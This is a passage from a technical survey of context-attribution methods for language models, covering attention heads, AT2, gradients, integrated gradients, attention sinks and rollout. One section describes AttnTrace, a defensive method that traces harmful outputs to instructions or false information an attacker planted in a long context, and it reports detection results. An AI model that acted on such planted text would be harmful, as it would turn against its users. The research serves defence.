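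The models depended on these few "retrieval heads". When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, performance on the hidden-sentence test fell below 50 percent in every model, while masking 50 random heads did much less damage. On questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads lowered the F1 score by up to 23.1 percent. Masking them made little difference when a model gave a short answer from its own knowledge.

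Basu, Morariu and colleagues reached a similar result by activation patching in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025). They gave models a context with an altered fact, such as the Space Needle being in New York, so a model that gave this answer must have taken it from the context. They then replaced the activations of selected heads with activations from a run on an unrelated context and question. Doing this for about ten heads reduced the average probability of the answer to below 5 percent. When the models answered from memory, a comparable effect required more than 30 heads.

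One of the heads involved in answering from the context concentrated its attention on the words that contained the answer. Basu and colleagues used this to build an attribution method that relies on a single head. But they also found that such heads attended strongly to the answer in the context even when the model answered from memory. So even a well-chosen head may show where the context contains an answer without showing whether the model used it.

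### How AT2 learns which heads to use

The retrieval score measures only a head's word-for-word copying, but models also paraphrase and summarise. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduced Attribution with Attention (AT2), which instead uses the effects of removing text to set how much each head counts.

Suppose a model has written a response to a prompt, and we want to score the prompt's sentences by how much they influenced it. For each head h, AT2 adds up the attention weights on all tokens of sentence s and averages this sum over the tokens of the response. If we call the result Aₕ(s), the sentence's attribution score is

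score(s) = Σₕ θₕ Aₕ(s)

where the sum runs over all heads in all layers and θₕ is a learned coefficient for head h. With equal coefficients, this is average attention. The same formula works for single tokens or whole passages.

The coefficients come from a set of training examples, each with a prompt and the model's response:

1. Remove each part of the context with probability 1/2, by masking it from every head.
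2. Compute the probability p that the model now gives to its original response, and convert it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).
3. Predict this number by adding up the scores of the parts that remain. This sum is a linear surrogate, a simple stand-in for the model in which every part contributes a fixed amount.
4. Repeat with other random removals and compute the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the measured log-odds. The loss is the negative of this correlation.
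5. Adjust the coefficients to reduce the average loss over many examples.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, which takes about 64,000 forward passes but is done only once per model. Scoring a new response then needs no ablations, only the attention weights and the fixed coefficients. Many fast implementations of attention never store the weights, but AT2 can recompute the relevant ones from saved hidden states. Even with this recomputation, AT2 took less than half the time of one forward pass and less than an eighth of the time of one backward pass on Llama-3.1-8B.

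### An example with two heads

Suppose a model has two heads and a context of two sentences. Sentence A, "The bridge opened in 1932", answers the user's question, and sentence B, "The city has three museums", is nearly irrelevant. Head 1 gives A a total attention of 0.50 and B 0.10. Head 2 gives A 0.05 and B 0.75. The rest of each head's attention goes to the question. The average over the heads is 0.275 for A and 0.425 for B, so average attention wrongly ranks B above A.

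We remove the sentences in every combination and measure the log-odds of the original response. The last two columns of the table show the predictions from average attention and AT2.

| Sentences kept | Measured log-odds | Sum of average attention | Sum of AT2 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.0 | 0.700 | 0.60 |
| A only | 1.2 | 0.275 | 0.50 |
| B only | −2.0 | 0.425 | 0.10 |
| Neither | −2.8 | 0 | 0 |

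Removing A lowers the log-odds by 4.0, and removing B lowers them by 0.8. Training starts with equal coefficients, which give a correlation of 0.70 with the measured log-odds. The correlation reaches 1 when the coefficient is 1 for head 1 and 0 for head 2. The scores are then 0.50 for A and 0.10 for B, the same five-to-one ratio as the effects. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so coefficients of 8 and 0 would give the same correlation.

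AT2 applies these same coefficients to new texts. If head 1 gives two new sentences weights of 0.10 and 0.40, and head 2 gives them 0.60 and 0.10, average attention scores the first sentence higher (0.35 against 0.25), while AT2 scores the second higher (0.40 against 0.10). AT2 makes this prediction without removing anything from the new text, and an ablation can then check it.

### Two measures and the main results

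Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated AT2 with two measures. One, the top-k log-probability drop, is a form of comprehensiveness. It measures how much the log probability of the response falls after removing the k highest-scoring parts. In the example with k = 1, average attention scores sentence B highest, and removing it gives a drop of 0.14. AT2 scores sentence A highest, and removing it gives a drop of 2.00.

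The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all of a method's scores, not only the highest. One removes random sets of parts, predicts each result by adding up the scores of the parts that remain, and computes the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and actual probabilities. In the example, AT2 has an LDS of 1. Average attention has an LDS of 0.8 even though it ranks the two sentences in the wrong order, because any method with positive scores correctly predicts the highest probability when everything is kept and the lowest when everything is removed, and those are two of only four cases here. Longer contexts with many random removals make the test harder.

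The evaluation covered news summaries and three question-answering datasets for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and the intermediate reasoning text of a third model. On both measures, AT2 consistently outperformed averaged attention and the size of each token's gradient. It did about as well as example-specific surrogates, which fit a new linear model to each text and needed at least 32 ablations per text to match it. Averaged attention did especially poorly on Phi-3.5-mini, but AT2 performed well there, so the model's attention weights did contain usable information that averaging obscured. In tests by Jantsch and colleagues on Qwen2.5-32B, however, averaged attention did better than integrated gradients.

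The learned coefficients do not suggest a simple rule for choosing heads. The largest ones were in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. *OmniTrace* (2026), which attributes the outputs of multimodal models, averages attention weights from the last third of the layers by default. This would leave out many of the heads that AT2 relies on in Phi-3.5-mini. When ablation data are available, *OmniTrace* can also learn a coefficient for each head, as AT2 does.

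Both measures depend on the probability of the response the model already gave. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) points out that they do not test whether the model gets the task right. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did test this in one experiment, using questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two passages, which are mixed with several distractors. They used AT2 to pick the most important passages and had the model answer again with only those. Its answers improved more than with average attention or with surrogates fitted to 32 ablations. For this test, they had trained AT2's coefficients on HotpotQA itself.

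### Attention over long contexts

Averaged attention can also be improved without selecting heads. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) average over all heads but change how they combine attention weights within and between passages. They aim to trace a harmful output back to text that an attacker has planted in a long context.

Within a passage, attention tends to concentrate on a few tokens, often full stops, and the weights on the other tokens are noisy. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five largest token scores in each passage. The model can also divide its attention between passages, for example when five are planted to produce the same output. In the extreme case where m tokens have identical keys, a head gives them equal weights of at most 1/m each. To reduce this competition, AttnTrace draws 30 random samples, each with 40 percent of the passages, and averages a passage's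 scores over them. On average, a sample contains two of the five planted passages.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives precision, the share of each method's top five passages that the attacker had planted. ContextCite is an example-specific surrogate method.

| Dataset and planted text | Average attention | AT2 | ContextCite | AttnTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
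| MuSiQue, instructions | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| NarrativeQA, instructions | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| QMSum, instructions | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Natural Questions, false information | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| HotpotQA, false information | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| MS MARCO, false information | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

AttnTrace had the highest precision on all six datasets. On MuSiQue it took 21.7 seconds per response, compared with 2.6 for AT2 and 411 for ContextCite. Since AttnTrace does not select heads, part of the apparent failure of averaging over heads must come from averaging over tokens and from competition between passages.

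These results show that attention can locate planted text, but not that it is faithful. Wang and colleagues also traced outputs of GPT-5, whose attention weights are not public, by running the same prompt and output through Llama-3.1-8B. Using Llama's attention, they found 92 percent of the planted passages on MuSiQue, about as many as for Llama's own outputs. Removing the five top-ranked passages reduced the attack's success against GPT-5 from 60 percent to 0. The method therefore found what caused GPT-5's answers, even though Llama's attention weights cannot record GPT-5's computation. They probably reflect how well each passage fits the output, which can be enough to find a passage that an attacker wrote to produce exactly that output.

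### Whether the evidence comes from the ablations

AT2 learns its coefficients from ablations, and its two measures also rely on ablations. One could therefore object that the ablations provide all the evidence and that attention weights are just a convenient input to a regression. A good fit to the training examples would prove little, because AT2 has 1,024 coefficients for Llama-3.1-8B. In the two-head example, two coefficients could have reproduced any effects of the two sentences.

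AT2 performs no ablations on the texts it is tested on. Its coefficients are the same for every new text, so any difference between the scores of two sentences must come from the attention weights. If the weights contained no information about the effects of removing a sentence, no fixed set of coefficients could rank the sentences of unseen texts well. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also trained coefficients on Dolly 15k, a general collection of instructions, and these did about as well on the four test datasets as coefficients trained on the tasks themselves. The change of task was modest, though, because the Dolly examples they used also involved summarization, information extraction and question answering.

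The comparison by Wang and colleagues is a harder test of transfer. AT2 had higher precision than average attention on the three datasets with planted instructions. It had lower precision on the three with false information, even though their questions came from datasets on which AT2 had done well in its original evaluation. Wang and colleagues suspect that the important heads differ between tasks and that attention spreads over competing passages. The spreading also affects average attention, so it does not by itself explain why AT2 did worse. Passage length may also have contributed, because AT2 adds up attention over a passage, which favours long passages, whereas the average-attention baseline divides by the number of tokens. Length made little difference in the tests with planted instructions, where every passage had 100 words.

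Researchers can also choose heads without ablations. *Reading Citations from Attention* describes a method that uses a separate language model to match each clause of an answer to the most similar sentence in the source document. It then selects the head whose largest attention weight most often falls in the matching sentence. Citations read from this head had F1 scores of 82.7 to 86.4 out of 100 on a benchmark of long documents, higher than the scores for citations that the models wrote themselves. But GPT-4o graded the citations only on whether the cited sentences supported the answer, and a sentence can support a claim that the model would have made without it.

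*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) measures how far a head's output in a given context departs from its average output for the same kinds of tokens. Using this measure to find heads whose outputs make a model carry out a task when injected into another run worked about as well as choosing the heads by intervention, and took a single forward pass. This is further evidence that useful heads can be identified without ablations, although a head's output depends on its value vectors as well as its attention weights.

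Different selection methods can favour different heads. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) scored the 1,536 heads of a model that handles text and images, once by their causal influence on the output and once by their average attention to the evidence. The causal scores favoured heads that copy from both text and images, while the attention scores favoured heads that specialise in one or the other. A large AT2 coefficient does not prove that the model depends on a head, because the head's attention may only correlate with the effects of removal. To show dependence, researchers must mask or patch the head itself, as Wu and Basu and their colleagues did.

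AT2 also has a limitation that better coefficients cannot fix. It assumes that a given amount of attention from one head always has the same effect, whatever value vector it multiplies. This fails in the earlier three-token example, where the token with the second-largest attention weight has the highest leave-one-out effect. A single coefficient can only keep or reverse the order of the weights, so that token comes second either way. The assumption is more reasonable for a head that copies, because attention from such a head consistently makes the copied token more likely.

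Cohen-Wang and colleagues name two further limits. AT2 does not capture interactions between parts of the context, and attention reflects all the tokens the model is considering, not only the one it generates. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, so the attention weights alone do not show which evidence favoured "cat".

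## The case for gradients

AT2 has to learn from ablations how much each head matters, because an attention weight doesn't show what the rest of the network does with the attended vector. Gradients don't need this training, because the chain rule multiplies together the effects of every step between a word's embedding and the output, including the value vectors, the feed-forward blocks and all the layers above.

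In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argued for input saliency methods over attention because saliency methods typically follow the whole computation from the word embeddings to the output, while an attention weight describes one point in the middle, where each hidden state may already mix several words. They observed that most papers in the attention debate wanted to know which input words mattered most to a prediction. The implied user was a model developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. Input saliency methods already existed for this purpose. Bastings and Filippova also thought it odd to test attention by comparing it with gradients when one could use the gradients directly, which takes one backward pass and about one line of code.

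Bastings and Filippova's position paper contained no experiments. They cited a study by Ding and colleagues on machine translation, the task for which researchers first displayed attention weights. In that study, saliency methods matched words to their translations better than attention did. Bastings and Filippova did not endorse any one saliency method, and they counted occlusion, which blanks out words one at a time, as a saliency method. Their argument therefore supports whole-path methods in general, and gradients only if they measure the right thing.

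### From sensitivity to contribution

Let f(x) be the logit of interest and xᵢ the embedding of word i. If we change that embedding by a small vector d, the output changes in proportion to the gradient ∇ᵢf:

f(x with xᵢ + d) ≈ f(x) + ∇ᵢf(x) · d

To estimate what the word contributed, we can set its embedding to zero, which means d = −xᵢ. Substituting this and rearranging gives input times gradient:

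f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0) ≈ ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ

Bastings and Filippova call this quantity saliency and distinguish it from sensitivity, which is measured by the length of the gradient. For f(x) = 5x and an input of 0.01, the gradient is 5 but the contribution is 0.05.

The second formula is exact if f is linear in xᵢ. Otherwise it applies an approximation for small changes to a large one, and it can fail completely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with the function

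f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the gradient is 0, so input times gradient is also 0. But setting the input to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Researchers call this saturation. Probabilities also flatten near 1, which is one reason to explain logits instead.

Integrated gradients repairs this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from a baseline to the input. Between 0 and 2 the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the true effect. In general, for a baseline x′,

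IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢf(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice, one approximates the integral with an average over 20 to 300 points. If the baseline is zero and the only point is the input itself, the formula reduces to input times gradient.

The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. To see why, let g(α) be the output at the point a fraction α of the way along the line from x′ to x. By the chain rule, the derivative of g is the sum over all words of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∇ᵢf at that point. Integrating this sum from α = 0 to 1 gives the total of the IG scores, and integrating the derivative of g gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′).

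Integrated gradients scores can add up to the correct total without each score matching the effect of removing its variable. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the first variable is the smaller one along the straight line from baseline to input, so integrated gradients gives it a score of 1 and the second variable a score of 0. But setting either variable to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so both have a leave-one-out effect of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues compare this with the Shapley-Shubik method, which gives each variable 1/2, and consider the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective.

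They also presented integrated gradients as the only method with certain desirable properties. Others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of attribution methods. These results limit the ways of dividing up the total, but the min example shows that a method can satisfy such axioms and still miss the effect of removing an input.

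### The choice of baseline for text

Applying integrated gradients to a sentence means moving the word embeddings from the baseline to their real values and summing each word's scores over the entries of its embedding. The scores depend on the baseline, as Sarpong and Commey show for f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). A baseline of (0, 0) gives each variable a score of 1/2, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives the first variable 0 and the second 1, and both results are correct relative to their baselines.

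A black picture is a natural baseline for images, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed the zero vector, but *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no discernible pattern in the resulting scores and suggested that a zero baseline may not suit word embeddings. Others use the embedding of the padding token, which lengthens short texts. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues that this embedding is untrained, so it may lie close to some words and far from others. It recommends the mask token instead, which BERT-style models learn to replace with any word.

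A good baseline should also give an output near zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the prediction. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports outputs of 0.05 for a sequence of 25 mask tokens and 0.80 for 25 padding tokens. With a single mask or padding token, the outputs were 1.36 and 1.40, so even the mask token is not neutral in very short texts.

The points between the baseline and the input are also a problem, because a vector halfway between a mask token and "terrible" is not the embedding of any word. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) therefore replaces the straight line with a path that stays closer to real embeddings. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* keeps the rest of the sentence fixed and moves one word at a time. Users must also choose the number of steps and whether to explain logits or probabilities. *Will You Find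 These Shortcuts?* (2021) combines two options for each of these choices with two baselines, which gives eight versions of integrated gradients.

Most current language models only predict the next token, so they never learn a mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training an 8-billion-parameter model to restore masked tokens, so the model has seen masked text in training. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) uses neither a baseline nor a gradient. It compares the probability of a response with its average over all tokens that could replace a given word, weighting each token by the probability the model assigns it there. This clearly defines what it means for the word to be absent, but it requires the response's probability under many replacements.

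### Attention, gradients and LIME in a single layer

In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) derived formulas for the explanations that different methods give for the same small classifier, which has one multi-head attention layer followed by a linear output layer. The formulas are easiest to compare for a single head. As in the earlier three-token example, let a be a token's attention weight, v the effect of its value vector on the output at full weight, and o the output. Let s be the token's score before the softmax.

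| Method | Score of the token |
|---|---|
| Attention | a |
| Input times gradient | av + s · a(v − o) |
| LIME, approximately | 1.5 × (av − a₀v₀) |

The gradient formula has two terms because an embedding affects the output in two ways. It determines the token's value, which gives the term av, and the token's key, which changes how attention is divided and gives the second term. The second term contains a(v − o), the gradient with respect to the token's score.

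LIME makes altered copies of the text by replacing random sets of words with a placeholder, whose attention weight is a₀ and value effect is v₀. The LIME formula is an approximation for long texts in which no word repeats.

For the three-token head, scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 produce the attention weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the placeholder contributes nothing, the formulas give these results, although three tokens are far too few for the LIME formula to be accurate:

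| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Input times gradient | −0.005 | 0.577 | −0.200 |
| LIME formula | 0.09 | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Leave-one-out effect | −0.09 | 0.36 | −0.24 |

Attention ranks the first token highest, while the other methods rank the second token highest and give the third a negative score. Input times gradient and LIME both come much closer than attention to the leave-one-out effects, though neither reproduces them exactly.

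Lopardo and colleagues show the same pattern in a real review. All the methods they tried marked "questionable" as important, but only LIME and input times gradient showed that it counted against a positive classification. Attention ranked "popular" highest, whether averaged over heads or taken from the head with the largest weight. They conclude that gradients and LIME are more informative because both include the output layer.

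These results apply to a model with a single layer and no feed-forward blocks. Lopardo and colleagues caution that the formulas may not hold for deeper networks, where approximation errors can accumulate.

### Gradients in deep models

In deep networks, raw gradients can change sharply between nearly identical inputs. A common remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. Sarpong and Commey point out that the average of the signed gradients is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the model. The explanation becomes more stable, but it describes a slightly different function from the original model. Many users instead average the sizes of the gradients, which does not give the gradient of any smoothed model.

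Madsen and colleagues' more basic objection is that a gradient predicts the effect of removing a word only if the model is close to linear between the inputs with and without that word, which standard training does not encourage.

Results from current language models support this concern. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) tested gradient methods on six classification datasets and seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction changes when the top-ranked words are removed, and higher is better. It averaged 0.35 for input times gradient and 0.41 for integrated gradients. On Qwen-2.5 1.5B, integrated gradients scored between 0 and 0.03 on five of the six datasets, so removing its top-ranked words hardly changed the prediction.

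### How softmax can hide an influential score

Edin and colleagues trace part of the problem to the softmax. Suppose a head gives two tokens attention weights of 0.5 each and a third token almost none. The first two tokens have a value of 1 and the third has a value of 0, so the head's output is 1. If we suppress the attention score of the first token, its weight shifts to the second and the output stays at 1. If we suppress both scores, the attention shifts to the third token and the output falls to 0.

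The gradient with respect to each of the first two scores is a(v − o) = 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. Edin and colleagues call this effect attention self-repair and prove that these gradients become small whenever all tokens with substantial attention make similar contributions. Input times gradient still credits such tokens through their values, because the term av is 0.5 for each. But it misses the influence of whatever made the head attend to them, which reaches the output through the queries and keys.

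Edin and colleagues looked for self-repair among the most important 1 percent of attention weights and found it in every input, an average of 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, suppressing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of suppressing each one alone.

Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the model's predictions unchanged but alters the backward pass in three places:

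- It recomputes the attention weights at a temperature of 2, which makes them more even. With weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 in the example, a(v − o) for the first token is only 0.005. At the higher temperature the weights become about 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the product rises to 0.031.
- It treats the scaling factors that keep hidden states in check as constants. Otherwise the rescaling partly compensates for the loss of a component and makes it look less important.
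- It halves the gradient where the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If a query is 4x and a key is 5x, their product at x = 3 is 12 × 15 = 180. Input times gradient gives 360, because it counts the effect through the query and the effect through the key in full. Halving restores 180.

GIM raised average comprehensiveness to 0.63. Its average sufficiency, where lower is better, was 0.29, compared with 0.47 for integrated gradients and 0.59 for input times gradient. A version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers came close to GIM and beat it on several combinations of model and dataset.

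Edin and colleagues also removed each change in turn, on five of the models. Averaged over all datasets, their results are:

| Version of GIM | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the softmax change | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without constant scaling factors | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The softmax change is the paper's main new idea, but it contributed least to the word rankings. Most of the gain came from two corrections that other researchers had already proposed. Self-repair may well be common but have little effect on word rankings, since most of the credit is still assigned through the values.

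The softmax change could matter more for ranking the connections between a model's components, where using gradients takes less compute than activation patching. On a benchmark that measures how much of a model's performance survives when only the top-ranked connections remain, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for integrated gradients and 0.93 for ordinary gradients. On the benchmark's other measure, which ignores the sign of the scores, GIM did about as well as integrated gradients. Edin and colleagues did not repeat the removal experiment on this task, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the softmax change.

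Self-repair also raises the question of which effect a gradient should estimate. In the example, the leave-one-out effect of each score is zero, and the ordinary gradient estimates it correctly. GIM instead approximates the effect of suppressing several scores together. Edin and colleagues compare the situation to a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner. Stopping either one alone would not save him, but calling both innocent would be wrong. They acknowledge that the right choice depends on the causal question, and that GIM assumes every perturbation affects all the interacting scores.

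### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on what integrated gradients and similar methods can guarantee. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between the output at the input and the (average) output at the baseline.
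- A linear method, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, gives each feature the score it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

Suppose a user wants to infer from a feature's score how the model responds to nearby changes in that feature, for example whether the output rises or falls. The user adopts some rule for deciding between two possible behaviours. The theorem states that for any such rule

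specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where the two terms are the worst-case rates of correct answers when the first or the second behaviour is the true one. Flipping a coin does equally well. The result requires the baseline to lie at least partly outside the range of changes in question. It also requires a class of models flexible enough to behave in one way near the input and in another way further off, which neural networks easily satisfy.

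With a single feature, completeness requires the score to equal f(x) − f(x′), so the score contains no information about the slope at the input. In the saturated example, the score is 1 and the function is flat at the input. A function that also went from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, but was rising or falling steeply there, would have the same score.

The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, which are not complete, or when the model is known to be linear. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients always show whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. The theorem also describes the worst case, which trained networks may not match, so they tested networks on five tabular and three image datasets, but none containing text. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost all experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on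 some of the tabular tasks, but no method beat chance on images.

For explaining text, the theorem's most important limit is that it covers only changes near the input, and replacing a word with the baseline is a large change. In the saturated example, integrated gradients gives the effect of that replacement exactly. It may not do so when several words interact, as the min example shows, but that is a separate weakness.

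*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different theorem, that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The theorem applies to any method that ranks features, so it is no reason to prefer attention to gradients.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs. They calculate that if the output cannot change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model is sensitive to any of ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90 percent. Leave-one-out tests on text need far fewer runs because they only compare each word being present with it being absent.

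## The case for hidden states and value vectors

An attention head multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, and the forward pass produces both. Researchers can therefore adjust each weight to account for its value vector without computing a gradient or removing any text. Those who take this approach argue that an explanation needs both, because the weight determines how much the head takes from a token and the vector determines what it takes.

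### Weight times length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote a head's output for token i as a sum with one term per token:

output = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here f(xⱼ) is the "transformed vector" of token j, which is its value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix. They measure a token's contribution by the length of its term, which is the attention weight times the length of f(xⱼ).

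Suppose a head gives a separator token a weight of 0.8 and a word a weight of 0.1. If the separator's transformed vector has length 0.05 and the word's has length 1.2, the separator contributes 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and the word contributes 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12, three times as much, although its attention weight is one eighth of the separator's.

Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, vector lengths typically varied by about 22 percent around their average, so the correction is modest for many tokens. It is large for separators, because the heads that attended to them most tended to give them the shortest vectors. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary words. BERT also gave common words shorter vectors than rare ones, but not less attention. In a German-to-English translation system,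 the lengths matched words to their translations more accurately than the weights did.

### Why heads attend to separators and first tokens

BERT's separator token marks the end of each passage. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to separators. Heads with a recognisable function attended to separators when that function did not apply to the text. The paper suggested that this attention is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so they cannot all be zero, but attention to a token with a very short value vector adds very little to the head's output.

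As support, the paper reported that the gradients with respect to the attention weights on separators are small, which suggests that changing those weights hardly affects BERT's output. The value vector is a factor in each gradient, so a short value vector is enough to make the gradient small. The small gradients and the short vectors are therefore largely the same evidence.

Language models that write from left to right treat the first token in a similar way, and researchers call such tokens attention sinks. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found in a range of models that the first token's value vector is 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one in the same head. If we treat it as zero, the head's output becomes, as *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows,

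o = (1 − a₀) Σⱼ bⱼ vⱼ

where a₀ is the weight on the first token and the bⱼ are the other weights, rescaled to sum to 1. The first token works like a volume control. At a₀ = 0.8, the head's output has a fifth of its full strength.

The sink's contribution is close to zero, but by the removal formula, removing the sink from the head would multiply the output by 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. Kobayashi and colleagues' norm-based measure correctly shows that the head takes little information from the sink, but not that the weight on the sink is unimportant. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, similarly warns against leaving special tokens out of an analysis if the attention to them matters when the model runs.

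Two results from 2026 help explain why training produces attention sinks. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) considers a task in which a model must act when a trigger appears and otherwise do nothing. Any single-layer softmax model that solves it almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on the start token at every position without a trigger. For deeper models, the proof shows only that this happens in at least one layer and at some of those positions. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) adds that once nearly all the weight is on one token, the other tokens cannot cancel its value, so that value must be close to zero for the head to do nothing.

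*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a softmax with 1 added to the denominator, which lets the attention weights sum to less than 1. This change cut the attention on the first token from 65 to 3.3 percent. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that this attention sink is useful because it keeps a deep model from mixing information from different tokens too much.

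### Attention rollout

Value vectors correct the attention weights within one layer, but the hidden states in upper layers already mix information from several words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured the effect of this mixing in a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the attention weights was 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

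Their remedy, attention rollout, multiplies the attention weights along every path from a word to an upper-layer position and adds up the paths. A layer also adds each token's old hidden state to the update, so Abnar and Zuidema assume that half of the new state comes from the old one. With W as the layer's attention weights, averaged over heads, and I as the identity matrix, each layer has the matrix

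A = 0.5W + 0.5I

and the rollout is the product of these matrices, with the last layer on the left.

Take a model with two layers that reads "not good" from left to right. "Not" can attend only to itself. In layer 1, "good" gives "not" a weight of 0.8 and itself 0.2, and in layer 2 it gives "not" 0.2 and itself 0.8. Each row below describes one receiving token, and a semicolon separates the rows:

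A₁ = [1, 0; 0.4, 0.6]

A₂ = [1, 0; 0.1, 0.9]

A₂A₁ = [1, 0; 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4, 0.9 × 0.6] = [1, 0; 0.46, 0.54]

The attention weights in layer 2 suggest that "good" depends mostly on itself. But 40 percent of the hidden state at its position already came from "not", and the rollout raises the total share of "not" to 46 percent.

In Abnar and Zuidema's model, the last layer's rollout scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the effects of replacing tokens. This was much higher than the correlation for the last layer's raw attention weights, but barely higher than that for the first layer's raw weights. Attention flow, a variant that treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could flow from each word, did about as well. On a sentiment classifier, where Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with gradients instead, all the correlations were below 0.15.

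The example also shows why rollout works poorly for left-to-right models. Any share that reaches the first token stays there, because that token attends only to itself. If every layer had the matrix A₁, the share of "good" would be multiplied by 0.6 at each layer and fall below 1 percent after ten layers. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias towards early tokens and recommended correcting for it.

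Rollout is still used. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to image classifiers and notes that it gives the same scores whichever class is being explained. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) interprets the scores as a summary of how attention passes information on, not as an exact account of how the hidden states change.

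### Residual connections and normalisation

Rollout's assumption that attention supplies half of each new hidden state turned out to be far off for BERT. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, split the output of the whole attention block into one vector per input token. The split includes the residual connection, which adds the old hidden state, and the normalisation step, which rescales the result. It is exact for a given input, because they use the scaling factor that the model computed on that input. They then measured how much of the output comes from other tokens:

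| What the measure includes | Average share from other tokens |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2% |
| Attention weights, with rollout's assumption | 48.6% |
| Vector lengths and residual connection | 22.3% |
| Vector lengths, residual connection and normalisation | 18.8% |

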